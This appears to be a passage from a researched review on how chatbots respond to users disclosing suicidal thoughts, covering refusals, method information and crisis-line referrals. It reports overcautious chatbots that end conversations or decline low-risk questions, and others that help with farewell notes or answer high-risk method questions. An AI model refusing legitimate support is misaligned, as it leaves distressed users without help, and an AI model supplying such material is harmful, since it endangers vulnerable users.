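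Other studies of phone prompts also had mixed results. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed 83 young outpatients in China, whose suicidal thoughts decreased on average, though not equally for everyone. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had answered prompts over a long period. Some said a prompt had occasionally triggered or intensified their suicidal thoughts, but the researchers found no evidence that the prompts had led anyone to act on those thoughts.

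Kivelä's participants each received 84 prompts, whatever they were doing at the time. Asking one question in response to what a user has just written is much milder. These results are a better argument against repeating a safety question after every message than against asking it once.

### Who needs to be asked

The fear that asking about suicide will plant the idea applies only if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. The user in the sample disclosure already has, so the useful question is how close they are to acting on the idea.

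Choosing a reply is harder when a user writes, "I can't do this any more," because they may mean their job or their life. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) gives a reason to ask about suicide. The researchers used language models to judge how much mental health support people needed from their written answers. The models tended to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them, since people often don't bring them up unprompted. A chatbot that asks only after a user writes the word "suicide" will therefore miss some suicidal users.

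Current chatbots often, but not always, ask about a suicidal user's safety. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, sent 17 chatbots scripts that each began by disclosing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act, and 72.6% of the first replies asked about the user's safety.

When deciding whether to ask about suicide, a chatbot should follow the clinical evidence over the common belief that asking causes harm. That belief is a prediction, and researchers have tested it repeatedly without finding the harm. People who dislike being asked can still reasonably care how the chatbot asks, so the question should be brief and calm.

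But The Mental Elf points out that ethics committees had approved all the studies in Blades's review, which probably had safeguards for participants, and that studies without safeguards might have different results. In a well-run study, somebody is ready to respond to a worrying answer. The research therefore offers little reassurance that a chatbot can safely ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" and then end the conversation when the user says yes.

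### What a refusal is like for the user

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied what happens when a chatbot withdraws. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their definition of a refusal includes changing the subject as well as messages such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," so it covers much of what counts as disengagement here.

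From the interviews, the researchers divided the experience into five phases, which begin before the chatbot refuses anything.

| Phase | What users described | What professionals said |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | One man had come to see ChatGPT as a friend, through newspaper articles and other people's stories | Users expect more than the chatbot can provide, so it should explain its limits early |
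| Trigger | A remark about alcohol and ageing set off a message that the chatbot could not give medical advice | A clinician would first ask what the person was looking for |
| Wording | Blunt refusals made people feel ashamed, while changes of subject felt distant | A person who feels hopeless may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help |
| Referral | Generic advice seemed dismissive, or pointed to help that the user feared or could not get | Human care is the safest default, but a bare phone number can feel like being hung up on |
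| Aftermath | Some users came to accept the refusal, and one switched to another chatbot | A therapist can repair the relationship after a breach of trust, which a chatbot may not be able to do |

The first phase explains much of the anger in the later ones. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend said he felt he was losing one when it refused to go on. A woman with a disability used chatbots to save her energy for the people she could see, and said she would be more alone without ChatGPT. A refusal hurt these users partly because the chatbot had sounded warm until then and suddenly sounded like a company. It also sent them back to services that some had turned to the chatbot to avoid.

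Gentler wording did not always help. The woman with a disability came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell that something she had written had set off a safety rule. When the chatbot politely changed the subject, she found it harder to work out why. That is a problem for companies that have replaced blunt refusals with smoother ones and assume that users will feel less rejected.

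The professionals understood that a refusal could feel like abandonment, but they generally still preferred to send people to human care. One cited the principle of doing no harm, arguing that nobody knows how a distressed user will interpret what a chatbot says, so it is safest to defer to a professional. The same person saw no good way to be sure an AI's response would be ethical, and considered deferring the least bad choice. Another said that a chatbot cannot judge a person's mood the way someone sitting in front of them can.

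These positions are closer than they look, because the users objected mainly to how the chatbot withdrew, and the professionals worried mainly about a chatbot taking on a crisis that needs a human. A reply that refers the user to a person and leaves room for the user to respond would address much of both concerns. It would not satisfy a professional who thinks almost anything more the chatbot says is too risky.

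### What the ratings can support

In the survey, both groups rated the psychological effect of refusals in written scenarios, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both averages are close to 4, which means "neither helpful nor harmful", so they don't show that professionals approve of refusals and users disapprove. The evidence that professionals prefer human care comes from the interviews.

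The gap of 0.43 points is also too small to rely on. If each person's ratings count as one answer, the margin of error is about one point either way. The two groups also rated different mixes of cases, because users saw scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals got theirs at random. The difference over time is more suggestive. Across both groups, the average rating was 3.49 for the effect within the first few hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer, so participants tended to think the negative effect of a refusal would fade.

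Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the others had to imagine one. The researchers built the scenarios from 18 incidents in the news and on Reddit, found with search terms such as "refuse", "reject" and "stopped working". As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, those sources lean towards bad experiences, because few people post about a refusal that did no harm. Many of the cases were not about suicide. The interviews with professionals covered a request for illegal drugs, an angry letter to a stranger and a user who wanted a romantic relationship with the chatbot. The study is good evidence of how a refusal can hurt, but it can't show how often that happens or how a refusal affects someone who is suicidal.

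### Fewer invitations to go on

A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing, by sounding kind and suggesting that the user get help but giving them no reason to write back. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured this in OLMo-2-32b, a language model whose code and training data are public.

Forty-three raters, 40 of them qualified mental health professionals and three trainees, played fictional clients. Each client had seven statements to make, each disclosing one risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event. The raters put the statements into their own words and marked whether each of the model's replies did five things, including recognising the risk and inviting the user to keep talking about it.

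Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the user to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to name the risk. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, so a test that checked only for those two things would have given it a nearly perfect score.

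Judd and colleagues interpret the decline as withdrawal in response to risk. However, each new message disclosed another risk factor, so risk and conversation length increased together. The model may offer fewer invitations in any long conversation, whatever the topic. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed equally long conversations about something harmless.

The model's behavior is also a poor guide to what chatbots do now. OLMo-2-32b dates from early 2025 and performed about as well as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026 usually offered to keep talking, even after the user had declined outside help. But the researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies may add to their apps, and a filter can cut off a conversation that the model would have continued.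 Whoever writes the rule should therefore test the finished app over several messages.

### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to have measured people's suicidal thoughts or actions after a chatbot refused to talk about suicide. Tang's participants gave opinions and recollections, and Judd's raters judged text. Nobody yet knows whether a refusal makes suicide more or less likely.

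Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot may cause when its safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. They present it as an idea for others to test, and illustrate it with a social media post by a user who had felt completely understood until a safety warning interrupted. They draw on psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly and without a transition counts as abandonment, partly because it can revive the distress of earlier rejections.

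The comparison fits some users better than others. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for months may well feel abandoned, as some of Tang's participants did, but a person who mentions suicide in the first message of a new conversation has no such relationship to lose. Ni and Yang themselves say that a user and a chatbot don't have a therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client, because they share no goals and the chatbot has no professional accountability.

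For that second person, the greater danger may be learning not to disclose suicidal thoughts again. One professional told Tang and colleagues that clients are often upset when a therapist acts on their suicidal intent, and may decide to say nothing next time. If a chatbot's refusal has the same effect, the harm will be hard for a company to detect, because it will record fewer disclosures and may mistake that for success.

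Dazzi and colleagues describe a trial with 605 people who had recently attempted suicide. Those contacted by telephone a month later were less likely to make another attempt over 13 months than those who were not contacted. In a smaller trial, two calls meant to encourage people to take up treatment were followed by better general functioning. Both trials tested adding phone calls from a person, so they don't show that taking away a conversation with a chatbot has the opposite effect.

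Ending the conversation might even protect some users. Many of Varadarajan's suicidal participants recalled harmful chatbot behavior, and a refusal would at least stop such a conversation from getting worse. This is the best argument for refusing, but it is a stronger argument against hours of unsupervised conversation than against asking one question and reading the answer.

A company could learn more without having the chatbot refuse to talk to anyone. In a trial, it could give every user the same acknowledgment and crisis line, and randomize whether the reply also ends with a question. With users' consent, researchers could ask a few days later about suicidal thoughts and whether the person had talked to anyone. Until someone runs such a trial, users know best how a refusal feels, and professionals know more about what can go wrong in a crisis. Neither group's view justifies refusing to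 discuss the disclosure at all, because bringing in a human meets the professionals' concern, and the chatbot can suggest that while it keeps talking.

### Declining a request without withdrawing

A chatbot will still have to refuse some requests from suicidal users. Ni and Yang propose refusing in stages. The chatbot acknowledges how the user feels, explains that a safety rule limits what it can do, offers two to four options and checks whether the plan suits the user. Tang's participants similarly preferred wording that attributed the limit to the system and did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

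The stages are too slow for someone who may be about to act. In one of Ni and Yang's sample lines, the chatbot mentions its safety rules and asks how that feels to hear before offering any help. A user with some intention to act should not have to discuss the chatbot's rules first. It makes more sense to combine the acknowledgment and the plain statement of limits with a question about immediate danger in a single reply.

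Suppose that the user in the sample disclosure adds, "Just tell me my family would be better off without me." The chatbot should not agree. A weak reply would be:

> I'm sorry you're feeling this way, but I can't discuss this topic. If you are in crisis, please call or text 988.

A better one, for a user in the United States, would be:

> I'm glad you told me. It sounds as if part of you wants to die and part of you doesn't. I won't agree that your family would be better off without you, but you can tell me what makes it feel that way. If you think you might act on this today, please call or text 988 now. I'm an AI, so I can't check on you or send anyone. How close do you feel to acting on it?

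Both replies decline the request and give the same crisis line. But "this topic" in the weak reply covers everything the user has said, including the disclosure, and leaves them wondering whether they should have kept quiet. The better reply refuses only one statement and specifies which one. It also responds to the user's mixed feelings about dying, which the weak reply ignores.

The reply gives the crisis line first so that a user who never writes back has still seen it, and ends with the question so that it is the easiest thing to answer. One of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed asks clients to rate their intent from one to five, and a chatbot could do the same if the user finds the open question hard. Nobody has tested this reply, and a team that adopts it should try the wording with people who have been suicidal before relying on it.

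The chatbot then has to base its next message on the answer. If the user writes "tonight", it should focus on getting them to a person. If they write that they have had these thoughts for years and don't intend to act on them, it can ask what has made today harder.

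## What to leave out: method information and safe messaging

A user talking to a chatbot about suicide may ask about ways to die, or whether anyone ever stops feeling like this. The chatbot should answer the second question but not the first. Most of the advice on what to share and what to withhold comes from safe messaging guidelines for journalists.

### What the guidelines say

The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued its guide for the media in 2000. The fourth version, *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists what to do and what to avoid, with reasons. National bodies offer similar advice. The American Association of Suicidology's *Media Reporting* tells journalists that some coverage can increase risk and that stories of recovery can protect people, and refers them to the WHO guide for details. WHO wrote for journalists, so the last column below is an inference from its advice.

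| Advice to journalists | WHO's reason | Possible equivalent in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Do not describe the method or the place | Vulnerable readers may imitate the act | Withhold both, even if the user asks |
| Do not reduce a suicide to one cause | Readers with the same problem may identify with the person who died | Ask about the problem, but do not agree that it makes suicide inevitable |
| Do not romanticize suicide or present it as a solution | Suicide may come to seem a normal response to difficulty | Do not agree that the user's death would solve anything |
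| Do not report what a suicide note said | The details can glorify the death | Do not help to write a note |
| Do not repeat stories unduly or give them prominence | Repeated coverage has the strongest link with imitation | No obvious equivalent |
| Report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts | Readers may adopt the same ways of coping | Ask what has helped before, or offer a real person's account |

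WHO also asks journalists to say where readers can find help and to list only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people.

### What happens after media reports

The best evidence for these rules comes from media reports of celebrity suicides. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) pooled studies that had counted suicides before and after media reports. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks.

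When the reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Some of those people might otherwise have died by another method, but total suicides also rose, which switching alone can't explain. The extra deaths also don't seem to be ones that would have happened a few weeks later anyway, because WHO notes that no matching fall in suicides follows.

Reporting on suicide in general had no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, which could easily be chance. This was a weaker test, since the studies typically followed suicides for only a day and the articles mixed harmful and helpful content. Still, it gives no reason to think that discussing suicide is dangerous in itself, which fits the research on asking people about it.

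None of these studies could randomly assign people to hear about a celebrity's death. Their results varied widely, and the reviewers found signs that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published. But there is also some evidence that changing news coverage can reduce suicides. WHO describes a city where newspapers adopted guidelines after sensational coverage of one kind of suicide. Suicides of that kind fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. Other changes in the city could have contributed, but it would be surprising if they explained such a large fall in the one kind of suicide the guidelines covered.

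### Stories of coping

Researchers call the harmful influence of media reports the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe whose hero dies by suicide. They call the protective influence the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of alternatives.

WHO traces the evidence for a Papageno effect to an Austrian study published in 2010. The researchers sorted 497 newspaper items into types and compared suicide rates before and after each item appeared. Rates tended to fall after stories about people who had got through a crisis without attempting suicide. The correlation was only −0.11, so these stories accounted for about 1% of the variation in rate changes. Items that gave contact details for a support service tended to precede slight increases. The contact details are unlikely to have caused these increases, and such items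 often contained sensational material too, so the study is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for proving them.

Randomised trials have since tested the idea more directly, and WHO counts eight that found protective effects. It also cites a meta-analysis in which stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. It isn't clear how long this benefit lasts. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) assigned 172 patients, nearly all in hospital, to read either a story of this kind or an unrelated article, and followed them for one week.

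The most striking result, which did not come from a trial, is a drop in suicides linked to an American hip hop song about getting through a suicidal crisis. The song's title was the national crisis line's number. During the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line took over 9,000 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9%, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%.

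A chatbot has no recovery of its own to describe and should not invent a person who recovered, but it could offer a real account. In *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) filmed young adults talking about how they had overcome a suicidal crisis, and asked others with recent suicidal thoughts what they thought of the films. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the films reduce suicidal thoughts. The chatbot can also ask how the user got through earlier crises, which draws on the user's own story.

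### How a chat differs from a news report

The 13% and 30% figures can't predict the effect of a chatbot's reply. News of a celebrity's death reaches millions of people at once, and some of them identify with the person who died. A chatbot replies to one person, who was usually thinking about suicide before the conversation began and has nobody to imitate unless they bring up a particular death.

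The rule against method information seems stronger in a chat than in a newspaper. Unlike an article, which gives every reader the same facts, a chatbot can adapt its answer to what the user has at home and clear up the doubt that was holding them back. WHO also lists people with mental health conditions or past suicidal behavior among those most likely to imitate what they read, and many users who ask a chatbot about suicide will belong to those groups.

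That is an argument by analogy, and no ethics committee would approve a trial to test it by giving suicidal people method information. The closest direct evidence is about physical access to the means of suicide. WHO lists restricting that access among the measures that prevent suicide, because a person who can't act during a crisis may survive it. Withholding information is a weaker barrier, since someone can look for it outside the chatbot. WHO reports that research on online suicide content is very limited. Some people at risk say that being online has reduced their suicidal thoughts, while a growing number of case studies describe people who learned about methods on message boards.

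The best objection to withholding method information is that it is available elsewhere. A determined user may find it within minutes, possibly on a site that encourages suicide, and may trust the chatbot less afterwards. But searching takes time, and a suicidal crisis can pass as quickly as it began. A chatbot that withholds the information but keeps talking also gives the user something to do other than search, which it could not do if it refused the whole conversation.

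### Rules that do harm when copied literally

WHO advises journalists to keep the word "suicide" out of most headlines, but not out of the article, and its examples of good wording include "suicide attempt" and "death by suicide". If a company turned the headline rule into a ban on the word, its chatbot would have to ask about "dark thoughts" or "hurting yourself" instead. Many people have dark thoughts, and some hurt themselves, without wanting to die, so the chatbot could not tell from a "yes" whether the user was suicidal. A user might also conclude that suicide was too shameful to name.

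The advice on respectful wording applies to chatbots more easily. WHO discourages phrases that treat suicide as a crime or death as a success, and a chatbot can avoid them with no downside. But it should not correct a distressed user who uses them.

The rule against mentioning methods can also be applied too strictly. A journalist has no reason to mention methods, but anyone assessing a suicidal person needs to know whether they have thought about how they would do it, because that is one of the steps on the Columbia scale. The chatbot can ask this without suggesting a method. To help make the user's surroundings safer, it may also need to refer to a method they have already mentioned.

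If a user says they want to die because their relationship ended, the chatbot should ask about the relationship. A lecture on the many causes of suicide would be cold, even though journalists should not attribute a suicide to a breakup.

Chatbots may already leave out too much. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that companies may have overcorrected towards caution.

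### Thirty questions graded by clinicians

Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide to test whether chatbots withhold the right information. The questions asked for statistics, help with suicidal thoughts or information about attempts. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and coded whether each of the 9,000 replies gave specific information.

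Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that none of the chatbots ever directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, while Gemini answered only 25% of them. At the high-risk level, ChatGPT answered 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. According to HealthDay, the chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to directly answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions than very-low-risk ones. Their responses matched the clinicians' judgment at the two extremes but barely distinguished the levels between.

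The chatbots also avoided some questions they should have answered. ChatGPT often did not answer directly when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A company that checked only for dangerous answers would have missed this problem.

The study appeared in August 2025 but tested chatbots from late 2024. Two later studies used the same questions. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in March 2026. The table shows how often each chatbot gave a direct answer.

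| Clinicians' risk level | Three GPT-5 models, lowest to highest | Ash | Five public chatbots, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 5% | 99% |
| Low | 89–93% | 27% | 98% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 18% | 71% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% | 48% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0% | 5% |

The public chatbots now follow the clinicians' grading more closely, on average, than the 2024 ones did. But they still answered almost half of the high-risk questions, and about a quarter of their direct answers at the top two levels did not refer the user to help. Of the 138 direct answers at the very-high-risk level, 125 were replies to a single question, so a company could have found and fixed most of the problem by testing one topic.

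Newer versions were sometimes less cautious. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-5 answered 34% of high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%. Between late 2024 and March 2026, the share of these questions that ChatGPT answered fell from 78% to 41%, while the share answered by one of the other two chatbots in the original study rose sharply. A company therefore has to repeat the test after every update.

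How a model is accessed also matters. When Cantor and colleagues reached the same models through the connection for outside developers, without the public apps' protections, direct answers to very-high-risk questions rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. A company that builds a game or a study aid on one of these models can't assume that its product has the safeguards of the maker's own app.

### Why fewer direct answers are not always safer

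A chatbot that gives fewer direct answers isn't necessarily safer, because it may be avoiding nearly every question. Ash gave by far the fewest direct answers in that study, and several of the study's authors, who work for the company that makes Ash, count this as a strength. Ash never answered a high-risk question, but it also gave direct answers to only 27% of the low-risk ones, which include a question from someone worried about a suicidal friend.

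Grok's public app shows this drawback more clearly. When a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, it did not answer directly in any of 100 attempts. The other four answered directly at least 90% of the time. Cantor and colleagues warn that directness is a coarse measure, that a direct answer can be the right one and that a refusal can do harm.

The clinicians also graded each question on its own, so their ratings don't reflect how much a disclosure changes its meaning. One low-risk question asks where to buy an everyday item, without mentioning suicide. All five public chatbots answered it every time, as they should when they know nothing else about the user. But if the same question comes right after "I'm thinking about killing myself", the chatbot should ask what the item is for before it helps.

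Longer tests suggest that chatbots often miss this kind of connection. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were much less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes, practical preparations for death and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material, which adding a crisis line does not make up for.

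### What users and families want

Users who want frank talk can reasonably expect a chatbot to say "suicide", give honest statistics and admit that recovery can be slow. The evidence on media reports gives no reason to withhold any of this. These users may also prefer that a chatbot refuse openly rather than change the subject, as one of Tang's participants did.

People ask about suicide methods for many reasons. A novelist may want a convincing scene, a nurse may be studying for an exam, and a father may be worried about what is in the house. A user in crisis may want to feel that there is a way out, without having decided to take it. A chatbot can't reliably tell these people apart, and mistaking a user in crisis for a novelist could lead to a death, which is far worse than leaving a novelist without some detail.

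Bereaved families have the most reason to want a firm block. 404 Media reported that the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT was responsible. But nobody seems to have surveyed such families about what a chatbot should withhold, and one family's lawsuit may not reflect the rule that most would choose. The clinicians' ratings and the media research support withholding method information, as these families would probably want, but they don't support blocking the whole subject.

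### A rule for method information

The chatbot should never give instructions for suicide or compare how deadly different methods are, whoever asks and whatever reason they give. This will inconvenience some students and researchers, but they can use a library instead. The chatbot can still give general statistics, such as how many people die by suicide each year.

After a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the rule against giving method information should also cover ordinary requests that could help with an attempt. It should apply for the rest of the conversation, including to stories and role-play. The chatbot will sometimes question a user who only wanted help with shopping, but it can limit the inconvenience by asking briefly and accepting a sensible answer.

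For a user in the United States, the chatbot could refuse like this:

> I won't give you information about ways to die. We can still talk about suicide, and about what is making you want to die. Are you thinking of acting on this today? If you are, please call or text 988 now.

The rule needs one exception, for users who say they have already harmed themselves. Their message may contain the words that trigger the block, and a standard refusal could delay their medical care. The chatbot should tell them to call emergency services immediately and say exactly what they have done.

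## Offering a crisis line

Most replies to a suicidal disclosure include a crisis line. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, hardly anyone who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support objected to it. But a referral helps only if the user contacts the service and the service helps them. Researchers know a fair amount about how people feel after they call, but much less about whether a chatbot's referral leads people to call.

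### What happens to people who call

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called the American national line in 2020 or 2021. Just over half had attempted suicide before the call, and about 42% had wanted to die more than they wanted to live. When interviewed, an average of 13 days after the call, 97.7% said it had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

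The first two figures are probably too favourable. The study had no comparison group, so callers had to guess what they would have done if nobody had answered. Counsellors invited people to take part at the end of the call, so the study missed anyone who hung up early. It also excluded callers who needed emergency services and could not include any who had died before they could be interviewed.

Earlier studies measured changes during the call. In one by Gould and colleagues (2007), callers' hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die fell by the end of the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the next few weeks, but intent did not.

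Results for written services may be more relevant to chatbot users, who are already typing. About two-thirds of suicidal people who used the national line's online chat found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes weaker results from a Dutch study of 526 crisis chats, in which about 20% of users felt better by the end and 33% did not seem to.

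Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines and judged 80% to be at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and neither compared people who could use a crisis line with people who could not. Such a trial would be hard to justify because it would mean turning suicidal callers away. In the better of the two trials, crisis centres across the United States took turns to train their counsellors in suicide intervention, while researchers listened in on 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. This is good evidence that the counsellor's skill makes a difference, and it suggests that the calls themselves have some effect.

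Counsellors' skill also varies. In an American study in the same review, researchers listened to 1,431 calls from 2003 and 2004 and found that counsellors had not asked about suicidal thoughts in half of them. About one call in six fell below minimum standards. Training has changed since then, but a user who says that a crisis line was useless may be describing the call accurately.

The newest review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicide-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 studies, 16 of them on phone or text-based services. Apart from a peer forum, these services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, mostly in the short term. The reviewers did not formally grade the studies' quality, so their more positive summary doesn't resolve the earlier doubts about bias.

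### Deaths after the launch of 988

The national crisis line switched to the three-digit number 988 in July 2022, and demand and funding grew. The latest evaluation, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, used death records going back to 1999 to project how many people would have died by suicide if earlier trends had continued (AJMC, 2026). In the two and a half years after the switch, the suicide rate among young people was 11% below the projection, according to the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*. Devi Shastri of the Associated Press put the difference at nearly 4,400 deaths.

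American suicide rates had risen for most of the previous two decades, and if the rise was about to level off anyway, the projected number of deaths would be too high. Two other results make that less likely to be the whole explanation. The fall was steeper in states that answered more 988 calls, and ScienceAlert reports that the researchers saw no similar change in England. However, states that answer more calls may also have better mental health care, and the comparison with England can't rule out other changes within the United States. Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, who did not work on the study, called the results "very heartening" but told Fortune (2026) that she wanted to see them replicated.

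Crisis lines probably help many of the people who call them, at least for a while, and 988 may have prevented some deaths. That is enough to justify offering a crisis line. But nearly all the callers in these studies had decided to call. People who call only because a chatbot persuaded them may be more reluctant to talk and could benefit less.

### What people did after a crisis conversation with AI

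*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* gives the most direct account of what people do after a chatbot offers them a crisis line. In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 American adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. Each wrote about one crisis in which they had turned to AI and what they did afterwards. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts: six practising clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as young people and rural communities.

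| What respondents did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a crisis line | 0% |

The first three rows add up to the 60% who took what the researchers call an evidence-based positive action. One respondent used the chatbot to get through the night and called their usual therapist in the morning. Only 38% turned to another person, because the 60% also includes people who used coping skills, which don't involve anyone else.

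Nobody reported contacting a crisis line, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling.

This result is striking, but it is weak evidence about suicidal people, because only four respondents described active suicidal ideation. Most of the others wrote about a conflict with someone close to them, a worsening mental health condition or feeling overwhelmed by their lives. A person who has just discovered a partner's affair may need a friend more than a suicide line. Even if half of all people with active suicidal thoughts called a crisis line when a chatbot suggested it, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of these four did.

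To protect respondents' privacy, the researchers did not ask for transcripts, so they could not count how many people had been given a crisis line number. Respondents were also already disinclined to use crisis lines. More than half had never tried one, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis.

### The chatbot as a bridge to people

Ajmani and colleagues concluded from the accounts and interviews that a chatbot should act as a bridge to other people. They borrowed a model from research on behavior change, in which a person contemplates an action, prepares for it and then takes it. Someone who tells a chatbot about a crisis is already contemplating help, and may be contemplating suicide as well. To use a crisis line number, that person has to go straight to acting. The researchers recommend that the chatbot help the person prepare to seek help, while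 also trying to make harm less likely.

One expert would ask whether the user has a person or place to go to tomorrow, and another would go through the people in the user's life to see who might be supportive. The experts also suggested that the chatbot could help the user practise what to say. An advocate who had worked in public health described an online quiz for people unsure about getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases. Each question taught them something about testing, and the result directed them to a clinic.

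It makes sense to help a frightened person work out whom to call and how to begin, but the study doesn't show that a chatbot can get people to reach out. Some of the 38% who turned to another person might have done so without the chatbot, and some might have done so sooner. The researchers warn that users could come to rely on the chatbot instead of contacting a person, and that slow preparation may not suit someone who needs help immediately. A user who intends to attempt suicide tonight should get the crisis line in the first reply.

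### Suggesting a professional or a friend

Varadarajan and colleagues had a larger sample and could test whether people whose chatbots suggested professional or crisis support were more likely to report contacting a professional. They found no detectable link. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 1.86.

This does not prove that referral is useless. If 30 in 100 users would contact a professional anyway, an odds ratio of 1.09 would raise that to 32, but the ends of the range correspond to 22 and 44. The data are therefore compatible with referral deterring eight users in every hundred or persuading fourteen more. The comparison was also limited, because 89.1% of participants had received such a suggestion at least rarely and most were already in treatment.

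Chatbots may also suggest a therapist most often to the people who will find it hardest to make an appointment, which could hide a real benefit. The researchers asked about contact with a professional, so we don't know who called a crisis line.

The association was clearer when chatbots suggested a friend, relative or peer. People who received this suggestion more often were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, plausible range 1.34 to 3.49). The range excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was. But the suggestions may not have caused the contact. A user who mentions a kind sister gives the chatbot someone to suggest, and is also more likely to ring that sister anyway.

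Even so, the result is a good reason to mention friends and family as well as professionals. This adds only a sentence, and the user may already have someone in mind.

### How often people follow up a referral

Search engines have shown crisis lines to people who search for suicide-related terms. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* describes these referrals as largely ineffective at getting people to use a crisis line, citing a 2019 analysis of archival data by Qijin Cheng and Elad Yom-Tov. The referrals are hard to evaluate, though, because a search company can count clicks but not calls people make later by phone.

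Uptake of a crisis line can be low even among people who visit a suicide prevention website. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch national crisis line. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line.

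People don't always act on a referral from a human either. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 654 callers whom counsellors on the American line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed up the referral. A company therefore shouldn't expect every user to call a crisis line when a chatbot suggests it.

### Asking what stands in the way

A chatbot could ask why the user doesn't want to call. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) tested this in 2017 on Koko, an app where users post about their problems and support one another. Morris co-founded the company behind the app.

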